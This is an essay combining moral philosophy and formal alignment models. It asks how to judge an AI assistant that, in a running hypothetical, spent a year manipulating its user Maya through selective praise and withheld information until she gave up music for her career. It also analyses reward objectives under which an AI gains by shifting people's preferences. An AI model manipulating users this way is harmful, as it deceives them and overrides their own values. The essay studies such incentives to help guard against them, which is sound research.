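Suppose Maya tries this in January. She is confident that she was right to skip a client dinner for a concert, and that her cousin was wrong to miss his daughter's birthday to close a deal. She considers the principle that paid work should come first. It conflicts with both judgements, and she is surer of them than of the principle, so she drops it. She then considers the principle that whatever people love for its own sake should come first. That fits both judgements, but it would require her to refuse overtime in a month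 when she can't pay the rent, so she adds the condition that they have enough money. The amended principle changes one of her other judgements. She has been practising on Sundays out of habit, though she would much rather see her friends, and she now thinks this is a mistake.

If she stopped there, she would have reached a narrow equilibrium, which makes the opinions she started with more consistent. Rawls wanted a wide equilibrium, for which she would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant background theories, such as what psychologists know about how people adapt to promotion. Any of her opinions could change. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish, since ideally the person considers every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but he thought people could get closer by comparing a few serious alternatives.

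### Where a manipulator can enter

A benevolent manipulator can change the judgements a person starts from. By December Maya thinks that skipping the client dinner was childish and that her cousin had a point. If the assistant then tells her what it did, and she reflects when she is rested and has nothing at stake, these opinions meet Rawls's conditions just as well as her January opinions did. The conditions exclude judgements that people make in bad circumstances, but not judgements that they came to hold in a bad way. Most defenders of the method also refuse to screen out unjustified judgements at the start, because they think people should decide what counts as justified during the process, when they can consider all the relevant theories.

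Rawls allowed people to discard judgements in which they have little confidence, which could make things worse for Maya. If any of her old attachment survives in December, it is probably a faint doubt about whether she should have given up the orchestra, and the rule would let her discard that doubt before examining it. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected to the rule on general grounds. He argued that people may well reject a hesitant judgement during reflection, but that their hesitancy is no reason to exclude it from the start.

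The assistant can also choose the arguments she meets. Suppose it tells her that adults tend to outgrow their hobbies, and she believes it because she has outgrown hers. The belief then seems to support the principle that work should come first, but it rests on the same change of heart as the judgements the principle was meant to explain. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, required background theories to have some independent support, so applying his method would reveal this circularity. It would not reveal the manipulation if the assistant introduced her to ten former musicians who are glad they stopped and to none who miss playing, because their testimony is independent of her judgements and may be entirely true.

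Nobody completes a wide equilibrium, so somebody has to decide when the person has reflected enough, and that decision can affect the outcome. Suppose Maya is as likely to favour the career as the orchestra on any given evening. The assistant discusses the question with her each evening and stops the first time she favours the career, congratulating her on having settled the matter. The chance that this happens within five evenings is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent. Even if every discussion were fair, she would almost certainly end up with the career.

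Defenders can reply that the method can take account of facts about manipulation. If Maya learns how praise affects people, she can treat that as a background theory and put less weight on the judgements that praise produced. This is an advantage over simply asking for her approval, but the method doesn't specify how much less weight she should give them. Peter Singer makes a related complaint. He calls wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous" because its defenders can absorb any objection into the process without settling it. T. M. Scanlon accepts much of the charge but denies that the method is empty, because it doesn't allow us to declare any class of judgements justified in advance, or to leave any class out.

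### What a better-informed self would want

Some theories of well-being use a hypothetical version of a person as the standard for what is good for her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that these theories are appealing because they make a person's good depend on her own motivations, even if she would have those motivations only in circumstances she will never be in.

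Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), uses a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly and vividly, at the moments when it bears on a desire. Nobody may use prestige, loaded language, rewards or punishments to influence the result. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. The assistant clearly didn't meet these conditions during its year with Maya, since it rewarded her with praise and withheld half the information. Maya could still go through the process in December, picturing the budget meetings as vividly as the drive home from rehearsal. If her ambition depended on praise, it might fade. But her love of music might not return, because vividly picturing a concert has less effect on someone who has stopped caring about concerts, so she could be left with neither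 desire.

Peter Railton's version uses an ideal adviser. In 1986 he proposed that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about herself and her situation and made no errors of reasoning. The theory relies on the informed self's advice because her own wants may be of no use to the actual person. A Maya who knew everything about management would not want to read an introductory book on it, but she might want the real Maya to read one.

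Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. To compare the orchestra with the career, the informed self must know what each life is like, and people may be able to learn some of that only by living it. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of the paper, distinguishes two ways she could do this. She could live the lives one after another and remember each one. But she would then begin the career with memories of decades in the orchestra, and it would not be the life of someone who had known nothing else. Or she could forget each life before beginning the next. She would then judge each life from within, and if her judgements conflicted, she would need a further rule for combining them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limitations which full information removes help give people their capacity to value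 things as they do. Maya's devotion to her orchestra, for example, may depend on its being the only one she has known.

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) gives two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that a person may not care what her adviser wants for her. An adviser with enough empathy to feel how a blunt person hurts her friends may want her to be gentler, but if the real person lacks that empathy, the advice may not move her. The other is that no such adviser could exist. Each life, unlike a flavour of ice cream, gives people the tastes by which they enjoy it. To appreciate both of Maya's lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

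These objections are strongest against theories that require complete knowledge. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that a theory could require only as much knowledge as the person is *capable* of having. Murphy also thinks a more modest information condition might avoid the criticism. One reader of Gwern's outline suggests that when some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we should call the two lives incomparable. That seems sensible, but for Maya it would mean that the assistant made her neither better nor worse off. Even if a modest theory gave a verdict, we would still have to choose whether to idealise the Maya of January or the Maya of December, as we did with "as judged by themselves".

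### Extrapolating what someone would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) uses an idealised self to describe what a superintelligent AI should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has not really helped him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his volition. Humankind's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together, counting only the wishes on which their extrapolated selves converge.

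Yudkowsky saw that extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes, and he proposed three rough measures of the problem. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they had one and demand it if they didn't. "Spread" is how much the conclusion varies with unpredictable factors. Box B is a very short distance from Fred's present wishes. Maya's love of management is further from her January wishes, and the spread is wide, because she might have ended up with either set of values depending on who advised her.

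In Yudkowsky's scheme, when spread and muddle are too great, the AI leaves the question open or shuts itself down rather than guess. He also wanted it to require much stronger evidence for pushing people towards something than for warning them off it. Under rules like these, the assistant could have told Maya in January that she might regret turning down a promotion, but it could not have tried to change her mind. Yudkowsky was even more cautious about people helping their friends. He thought they should act on a friend's supposed deeper wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people are too fond of interfering in one another's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that decision.

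### Too many ways to idealise

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. One can idealise a person in many ways, and the results may differ. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An idealised self who reads it will become an egoist who is glad to have seen the truth, while one who doesn't will remain an altruist who avoided brainwashing. Full information seems to require reading the novel, but the altruist has reason to hesitate.

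One way to tell insight from brainwashing is to ask whether the method would have worked whatever its content. By this test praise counts as brainwashing, since the assistant could have praised Maya's concerts and made her care less about work. But Carlsmith points out that people would also have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and few of us regard that as brainwashing. The test also fails to catch the novel, which changes people through its content.

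He then considers three ways of choosing the right procedure, and finds problems with each. We could pick one that is right for everybody, such as giving people full information. But a mind that knew everything would be so unlike the person that they might not understand its preferences, and reading the same books in a different order might produce different values. We could instead use the procedure the person now favours. But people may be torn between several, and some would choose to stop inquiring early and keep their false beliefs. In Maya's case, the assistant may also have changed which procedure she favours. In January she would have talked the question over with other players, but in December she might ask the assistant.

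The remaining way is to use whichever procedure the person would choose after being idealised. This is circular, and Carlsmith remarks that "self-ratification is too cheap". Someone who could brainwash a person into wanting only paperclips could also brainwash them into seeing the experience as enlightenment. A benevolent manipulator like Maya's assistant could easily teach her both to care about her career and to regard a year of its advice as the ideal form of reflection.

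A reader of the essay suggests that a person defer to a slightly better-placed version of themselves, who then decides on the next small step. This would rule out sudden conversions, and it works well when the improvements are obvious, such as more sleep or more time to think. Over a long series, however, small changes can add up to values the person would have rejected at the start, as with the pills that each make a person slightly more murderous.

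The philosopher David Enoch asks the more basic question of why anyone should idealise at all. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, it makes sense to correct Maya's judgement if it is evidence of some independent fact about her good. A theory on which her judgement creates her good needs some other reason to prefer the corrected version.

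Carlsmith thinks idealised selves can still be useful. Perhaps most procedures would lead to similar conclusions, and even if they don't, they may agree on some things. He doubts that any plausible version of himself would want to spend his life eating bricks. Whichever procedure Maya used, reflection might likewise rule out a career that destroyed her health and friendships, but leave open the choice between a decent career and the orchestra. Carlsmith suggests treating the various idealised selves as advisers and accepting responsibility for the choice. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding how to live, but it doesn't help an evaluator much, because by December Maya has already chosen, with values that the assistant gave her.

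### Changes that better information explains

Some changes of preference don't need a theory of this kind. When Fred switches to box B, he has learned a fact, but he wants the diamond as much as before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not the basic facts about what someone wants. If so, a preference can change because the person has better information but the same values, or because their values have changed.

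An evaluator could estimate how much of Maya's change is of each kind by giving her, in January, the facts she would otherwise learn during the year. By her earlier values she prefers the orchestra by 3 points, and by her later values she prefers the career by 6, a swing of 9 points. Suppose that when she learns how pleasant her new colleagues would be, she raises her score for the career from 4 to 5 and leaves the orchestra at 7. Information then accounts for 1 of the 9 points, and the assistant could have produced that part of the change by telling her the truth.

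Some of the other 8 points may reflect things that people can learn only by doing the job, and the rest reflect a change in values. Vivid experience makes learning hard to separate from a change in values. Carlsmith imagines people who try a machine that produces intense bliss and come out believing that time in it is the highest good. They may have discovered how good bliss is, or the machine may have conditioned them as a drug would, and the facts fit either explanation.

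Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person means once the person's preferences change. They would align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, using standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on, instead of looking for the right set of preferences. Such a standard could forbid selective praise without any view on whether Maya's January or December values are better. Like a process test, it therefore leaves open whether she gained or lost. Formal models that optimise one privileged set of a person's preferences can't leave this open, because somebody has to choose which set to optimise.

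### Reflecting from both starting points

We can test the hope that reflection will settle Maya's case. She would reflect once from her earlier values and once from her later values, and the evaluator would check whether her conclusions matched. The evaluator would also vary the order of the arguments. One person can't do this properly, because in December she would remember what she concluded in January, and could only imagine what it was like to start from her old values. Suppose instead that researchers recruit 400 amateur musicians, each with a promotion in reach. Half reflect before using an assistant like Maya's, and half after using it for a year. Within each half, 100 people hear the case for music first and 100 hear the case for the career first. Everyone receives the same facts, including a full account of the assistant's methods. The table gives three invented results, as the percentage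 in each group who conclude that the life with the orchestra would be better for them.

| Invented result | Before the year, music first | Before the year, career first | After the year, music first | After the year, career first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions agree | 82 | 80 | 79 | 81 |
| Starting values matter | 85 | 83 | 22 | 19 |
| Order matters | 74 | 31 | 71 | 28 |

If the conclusions agreed as in the top row, the assistant's critics would have a strong case. Most of its users would reject their new lives on reflection, even with the values it gave them, so an evaluator would not need to choose between the two sets of values. If the groups agreed on the career instead, the assistant would mostly have brought people to a view they would have reached by themselves, though it would still have manipulated them. Agreement would not prove either conclusion true. Brandt objected that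 people's confidence in their starting judgements is no reason to think those judgements credible, so a set of beliefs might be coherent but false. For example, everyone in the trial might have absorbed the same exaggerated respect for job titles, or for classical music.

The test might distinguish Maya from the man who believed he deserved no rest, even though their scores are identical. His belief probably conflicts with other things he thinks. He would tell a friend in his position to take the weekend off, and he may be unable to explain why he deserves less than the friend does. Reflecting from his earlier values could therefore lead him to give up the belief and agree with his later self. Maya's love of music conflicted with nothing else she believed, so she would have less reason to abandon it. The test might not distinguish them if the man were a consistent ascetic who expected his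 friends to work all weekend too.

If starting values mattered, as in the middle row, the disagreement could have several explanations. Scanlon recommends tracing two conflicting equilibria back to the point where they separate and asking whether either person made a mistake there. Perhaps those who had used the assistant had forgotten how much they enjoyed playing, and a few evenings with their old orchestra would bring the groups into agreement. But there may be no mistake, in which case Scanlon would accept that both conclusions are equally justified, and the evaluator would again have one verdict of −3 and another of +6. Rawls allowed that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the starting judgements and the course of reflection may both affect the result.

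The result in the bottom row would discredit the reflection more than the assistant, because whoever chose the order of the arguments would largely have decided the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and framing of moral problems affected even professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Varying the order is therefore essential, because two groups who heard the same arguments in the same order might agree for that reason alone.

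Agreement between two reflections is weak evidence if one AI guides both. Suppose an evaluator thinks two possibilities are equally likely. Either Maya's values support the career on reflection, and each reflection favours it 90 per cent of the time, or the question is open, and each favours it half the time. With independent guides, both reflections favour the career with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if her values support it and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the question is open. If both do favour it, the evaluator should be 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25), or about 76 per cent, confident that her values support it. But if a single assistant guides both reflections and steers each to that conclusion 90 per cent of the time from any starting point, the probability is 0.81 in both cases, and the evaluator should stay at 50 per cent. An evaluator who thought the assistant equally likely to be steering or guiding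 fairly would reach about 60 per cent.

The guide could push both groups towards the career without intending to, if it shifted people's priorities towards self-enhancement, as the chatbot tested by Rahman and colleagues did. Using a different company's model might not help much if the two models learned from similar text and human ratings. It would be better to have the musicians' colleagues and conductors agree on a fixed list of arguments beforehand, and to have some groups reflect without any AI.

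### Language models as guides to reflection

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built one such guide in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, using a language model to help people work out what they meant by a value such as respect. Participants judged examples of a software agent's behaviour and explained why. The model then suggested which features they seemed to be relying on and others they might consider. Participants replied, and could change their minds. Afterwards the system asked them about the example on which it was least certain of their view. A language model then used the whole conversation to predict their judgements of new examples.

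In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples on a small grid respected the other agents' orchards. In another, nine people decided whom a driverless car should endanger in a series of dilemmas. Each participant then judged 50 new cases, and the system predicted these judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a similar system without the reflective conversation.

This is modest but useful evidence that a short conversation can help a model learn what one person thinks. It doesn't show that the person's view became better considered. The participants gave their 50 judgements after the conversation, in which the model had proposed features to them. The model may have predicted the judgements better because it understood the participants better, or because some participants had adopted its suggestions, and accuracy alone can't separate these explanations.

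A follow-up could separate them by collecting judgements before and after the conversation, and by giving half the participants a guide that proposed different features. If people who started with the same views came to rely on whichever features their guide had mentioned, the guide would be supplying part of the view it then predicted.

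## Formal models of an AI that can change the preferences it serves

A developer who trains an AI to serve Maya's preferences needs to give it a score to increase, and that score must be based on the values she holds at some particular time. In a formal model, the choice of time is part of a formula, so we can calculate how the AI would treat her under each choice.

### A model in which the person can change

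The standard model for training an AI to act over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the AI adds up its rewards. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. For Maya's assistant, a state might be a Thursday evening when she is tired and has a rehearsal at seven, an action might be mentioning the drive, and the reward might be her rating of the evening.

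This model has a single reward function, which never changes. In Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person has a cognitive state, θ, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. Maya's θ in January differs from her θ in December. An action can change the world, the person, or both. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action a. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in θ would give to the move from s to s′.

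The term "cognitive state" is broad because existing methods of learning from people's feedback can't separate their values from their moods, biases and beliefs. Such a method may count clicks on clickbait as a preference for it. R_θ is what the best available method would learn by asking someone in cognitive state θ to score each possible move, so R_θ can change even when the person's lasting standards don't.

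For each θ, one or more policies are best by that θ's scores. If some policy is best by every θ's scores, the case is normatively unambiguous, because the AI can choose that policy whichever θ's scores it uses. Otherwise, the case is normatively ambiguous. Maya's choice between the orchestra and the career is ambiguous, since her earlier scores favour one and her later scores favour the other.

Making θ part of the world's state and writing one reward function that takes it into account does not resolve the ambiguity, because the developer still has to decide whose values count. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any such decision once it is expressed as a rule for scoring whole histories. The developer stores the history in the state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is the history's score.

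### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can either do nothing or push conspiracy theories at a man called Bob. He strongly dislikes them at first, but one push converts him, and afterwards he wants more.

| Score for one step | AI does nothing | AI pushes conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his natural values | +10 | −100 |
| Bob after conversion | −100 | +100 |

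Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. The first push scores −100, because he is still his natural self when it happens. Every later push scores +100.

| Horizon | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it pushes at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

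Converting Bob yields more total reward than inaction from the third step on, and the advantage then grows by 90 a step. If the AI instead maximises final reward, which scores every step by the values Bob ends up with, conversion is better even with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob gives the push that converted him +100, whereas the natural Bob gives inaction +10.

A defender of real-time reward could say that if the scores are right, Bob is better off converted, and if the conversion is terrible, his natural self should have given it a lower score. If he had scored the push at −1,000, conversion would give the higher total only from the thirteenth step. But the converted Bob could raise his own score to +1,000, and conversion would again give the higher total from the third step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two Bobs could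 keep outbidding each other indefinitely. Adding their scores also makes sense only if a point means the same to both.

Real-time reward can favour an influence that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, someone initially scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and after being influenced scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. But over two steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. Pettigrew's averaging rule can also override a preference that a person has either way, as with the two dinner menus, whereas Carroll and colleagues think an AI should respect a judgement that every version of the person shares. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Pettigrew's diner is choosing for himself and the AI is choosing for someone else.

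### What would have happened anyway

To say that an AI influenced Bob, we need to know how he would have developed without it. The inaction baseline describes this as the probability of each possible sequence of θs under a policy of always doing nothing. A policy influences a person if it leads to different probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

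This definition does not depend on intent. If a video service recommended videos at random and they changed people's tastes, the service would count as influencing them, even though nobody had designed it to.

The baseline is harder to identify than to define. For Maya's assistant, inaction might mean saying nothing all year, or it might mean that she never installed the assistant and asked her sister for advice instead, which could have led to a different December. In an example about news recommendations, the AI has to show people something, so Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary. The baseline also isn't a guide to what is good for someone, since the man who believed he deserved no rest would go on believing it if left alone.

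### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. Some use the inaction baseline, and others differ only in which θ they use for scoring. A second example shows why all eight are needed. Parfit, discussing whether past desires matter, imagined someone who had longed in his youth to be a poet but no longer wanted to be one. In the model, Derek wants to be a poet, and an AI can encourage him to become one. Being a poet makes him dislike it, so he then scores each further step of that life at −10, although his earlier self would score it highly.

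In the table, R(θ, t) is the score that someone in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. Derek and Bob start in θ₀, are in θₜ at step t, and end in θₙ. Each formula is a different possible objective, and the AI maximises its expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | Converts him if the horizon is at least three steps | Leaves him alone |
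| Final reward | Σₜ R(θₙ, t) | Converts him at any horizon | Encourages him until the last step, then stops |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he starts that way | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(θ, t) | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), allowing only policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
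| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he is already | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | Depends on which Bob the developer chooses | Depends on which Derek the developer chooses |
| ParetoUD | Every θ scores the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy is better for one θ and no worse for the rest | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

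Under initial reward, an AI scores everything by θ₀, but it can still gain by changing the person's preferences. In Derek's case, the life that his earlier self scores highest is one that changes him, so the AI encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it while he is miserable. Bob's case shows a different fault. If the AI first meets him after his conversion, it keeps him converted, and if he drifts back by himself, it converts him again. Relearning his preferences every year need not help, since the converted Bob may ask to stay as he is.

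Under natural shifts reward, the standard changes as the person's preferences would have changed without the AI. Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet, so the AI still pushes him into a life he hates. Final reward leads to an odder policy, in which the AI encourages Derek until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns and he approves of the years he spent as an unhappy poet. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles the usual way of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers. Privileged reward includes proposals such as Yudkowsky's, in which θ* is an idealised self.

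Maya's scores give a similar split. Final reward favours the assistant by 9 to 7, and real-time reward also favours it once the horizon is long enough. Initial reward favours leaving her alone by 7 to 4, and so does natural shifts reward, because her values would not have changed without the assistant. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD both rule out the change. Myopic reward is less predictable. An assistant that considers only tonight may praise her report because she enjoys praise, and a year of this could change her values without the assistant planning it. The overworked man has the same scores as Maya, so if each of his evenings also scores the same as hers, all eight objectives treat the two cases alike.

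### Long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about real-time reward for cases with finitely many states and two cognitive states, in which actions have deterministic results and the person can't change back. Suppose that after the change some policy earns a higher average reward per step than any policy could have earned without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is best by real-time reward changes the person. In the proof, the reward lost in bringing about the change may be large, but it is limited because the change takes a limited number of steps, while the gain from the change grows with the horizon.

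Suppose Maya would report a satisfaction of 4 in each of the six months when the assistant is changing her, 9 every month afterwards, and 7 every month if left alone. The change lowers her total by 18 points over the six months and then raises it by 2 a month, so it breaks even after another nine months. An assistant with a horizon of more than fifteen months would therefore get a higher total by changing her. A more painful change would only lengthen the horizon needed. The theorem takes the two averages as given, so it applies equally to a change that frees someone from a cruel belief and to one that makes them easier to please.

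One response is to give the AI a short planning horizon, which prevents some kinds of influence because they take too many steps or bring their reward too late. But a short horizon can also keep the AI from taking account of the later harm its influence does. An AI that plans one step ahead may choose clickbait because people click on it now, whereas one that plans further ahead takes account of the trust it would lose. YouTube's researchers explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon might also give the AI a reason to encourage addictive use, though.

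The incentive to influence someone can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In an example from the paper's appendix, leaving someone alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them takes two steps that lose 10 points each, then earns 9 points on the next step and one point less on each step after that.

| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
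| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

A developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive they meant to remove.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. Suppose a recommender always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It makes no plans, but its predictions come from sessions that earlier versions produced. Each round of retraining improves on the last policy, and under ideal conditions retraining ends with the policy that long-term planning would have found. Real recommenders don't meet those conditions, because their predictions are imperfect and their users keep changing.

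### Improvements that every self accepts

ParetoUD avoids choosing between θs. It considers only unambiguously desirable policies, which the person would score at least as high as inaction in their initial cognitive state and in every other state the AI could bring about. From these, it chooses a Pareto-efficient policy, meaning that no other policy among them is better for one θ without being worse for another. Each θ compares policies only on its own scale, so a point need not mean the same to January Maya as to December Maya.

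This is a formal version of looking for goods that rank high under both sets of values. It would allow an assistant to help Maya sleep better if that were the only effect, but it would forbid the year she actually had, which scores 4 against 7 by her earlier values. Carroll and colleagues also describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would be glad of either career after choosing it, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The objective therefore allows an AI to encourage either career but doesn't determine which one, so what Taylor comes to want depends on whoever builds the AI, or on chance.

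Inaction always passes the test, because the test compares each option with inaction, and in many cases nothing else passes. The AI may not influence Bob, which seems right, but it also may not help the overworked man, because his earlier values would rule out the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

The rule also becomes stricter as an AI becomes more capable, because each new state of mind that the AI could bring about adds another θ with a veto. If Maya's assistant could make her despise sleep, the preferences she would then have could rule out helping her sleep better, even if the assistant had no intention of changing her in that way.

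ParetoUD also doesn't deal fully with manipulation. Someone who hates being steered can block an action such as selective praise if their reward function gives it a low score. But reward functions in the model can't score the change from one θ to another. January Maya can object to the assistant's methods and to the life she would lead, but she can't object separately to becoming a person who doesn't care about music. Carroll and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest letting reward functions score changes in themselves.

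### The same numbers with a different story

Diana, the tired user whom an AI trainer nudges to exercise, has the same scores as Bob. When she is tired, she gives inaction +10 and a nudge −100. Once energised, she gives inaction −100 and a nudge +100. Replacing exercise with conspiracy theories leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it reverses many people's verdict on the nudge.

Suppose an AI meets either Bob or Diana at random, and it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. The states, actions, probabilities and scores are the same in both cases, so an objective that depends only on these recommends the same action for both and must be wrong about one of them. Perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences would not help, because the example already assumes it.

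One objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that developers could ever include everything relevant, or that people's scores would reflect it. A developer can choose a suitable objective by hand for a single case, but a general assistant must apply one objective to thousands of cases that nobody has examined. Bob and Diana may still differ morally, but the result shows that the difference has to come from information beyond their preferences and how those preferences change.

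### Penalising the shift, or leaving it to the person

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed a more practical approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of users' choices to learn how preferences tend to change, then use it to predict, before release, how a new recommender would change them. The developer defines a region of "safe shifts", such as those that would have occurred without interference from the system, and trains the recommender to keep users within it. In tests on simulated users, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. These results show only that the method can work when the model of people is accurate.

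A large enough gain in satisfaction can also outweigh a penalty for shifting preferences. Maya's preference moved by 9 points, and her reported satisfaction rose by 2. If the assistant loses k points for each point of movement, it still benefits from changing her when 2 − 9k is above zero, so when k is below about 0.22. If it could raise her satisfaction by 5, k would have to be about 0.56 to deter it. A strict cap on the shift avoids this problem.

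The economists Bernheim, Braghieri, Martínez-Marquina and colleagues (2021) model a person who changes her own preferences. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people adopt worldviews, which determine how they judge their own and other people's well-being. A trait called mindset flexibility sets how much weight someone gives to the worldview she expects to have, relative to her present one, when she evaluates the future. With Maya's scores, the calculation is the same as under Pettigrew's averaging rule, so she would choose to become career-minded only if her flexibility were above 0.6. Unlike Pettigrew's weights, though, mindset flexibility describes how she actually decides, not how she ought to.

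The theory suggests a test that the AI models lack. If Maya's flexibility in January was 0.3, she would not have chosen the change herself, and the assistant overruled her. If it was 0.8, the assistant brought about a change she would have chosen if someone had explained the options. The evaluator would have to measure her flexibility in January, because an assistant might raise it by praising her all spring for keeping an open mind.

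### Constructive Alignment and its constraints

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, builds on the dynamic-reward model but gives up the search for one right objective. Its AI estimates a person's true well-being over the whole period, which nobody can observe directly, and tries to raise it within five constraints on how the person may change. The model divides preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values) and tracks beliefs separately. It also separates the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames options, which is the designers' responsibility.

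The reflective-endorsement constraint limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the period once it is over. It requires D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is her final preference state, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the developer tolerates. D is high if, at the end, she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The paper does not specify how to measure D. One simple measure is how many points higher the best alternative life scores than the one she has.

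| Maya at the end of the year | Score for the life she has | Score for the alternative | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant left her alone | 7 (orchestra) | 4 (career) | 0 |
| The assistant stopped halfway | 5 (career) | 6 (orchestra) | 1 |
| The assistant changed her completely | 9 (career) | 3 (orchestra) | 0 |

The constraint accepts a benevolent manipulator that finishes changing a person's values. With a tolerance of 0.5, it rejects only the assistant that left Maya with some of her love of music, so an assistant that has begun to change her has a reason to continue. The paper mentions requiring endorsement over a longer window instead, which would help only if the window included a time when she still had her earlier values. Including the assistant's methods among the possible revisions would also help, because December Maya might prefer to have reached the same career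 through honest advice.

The inner-coherence constraint adds up the disagreement between the four layers over time and limits the total. It is meant to stop an AI from satisfying people's momentary wants at the expense of their deeper commitments. It would restrict an assistant that tempted Maya to skip rehearsals while she still thought of herself as a musician. But an assistant could avoid the disagreement by changing her wants, goals, identity and values together. By December, all four favour the career.

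Bounded influence is the constraint most likely to stop Maya's assistant. It limits the sum of the monthly differences between her average preferences under the assistant's policy and under a baseline policy. Suppose the assistant moves her preference towards the career by 0.75 points a month, and the limit is 7. The differences after one, two, three and four months are 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, which add up to 7.5, so the constraint stops the assistant in the fourth month, just as she becomes indifferent between the two lives. But the total keeps growing for as long as any difference lasts, so a tutor who permanently made a student like chemistry one point more would exceed the same limit in the eighth month.

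The formulas also have gaps. The paper describes its second limit as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula restricts how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, so a sudden shift would satisfy it if the distance were small enough. And because the constraint compares averages, an assistant could choose at random between pushing Maya 9 points towards the career and 9 points towards music. Her average preference would match the baseline, even though the assistant was certain to change her a great deal. The definition of influence in Carroll and colleagues' model would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences.

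The paper lets the baseline vary with the setting. For an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would have done. Maya's year might count as no influence if the baseline were an ambitious career coach.

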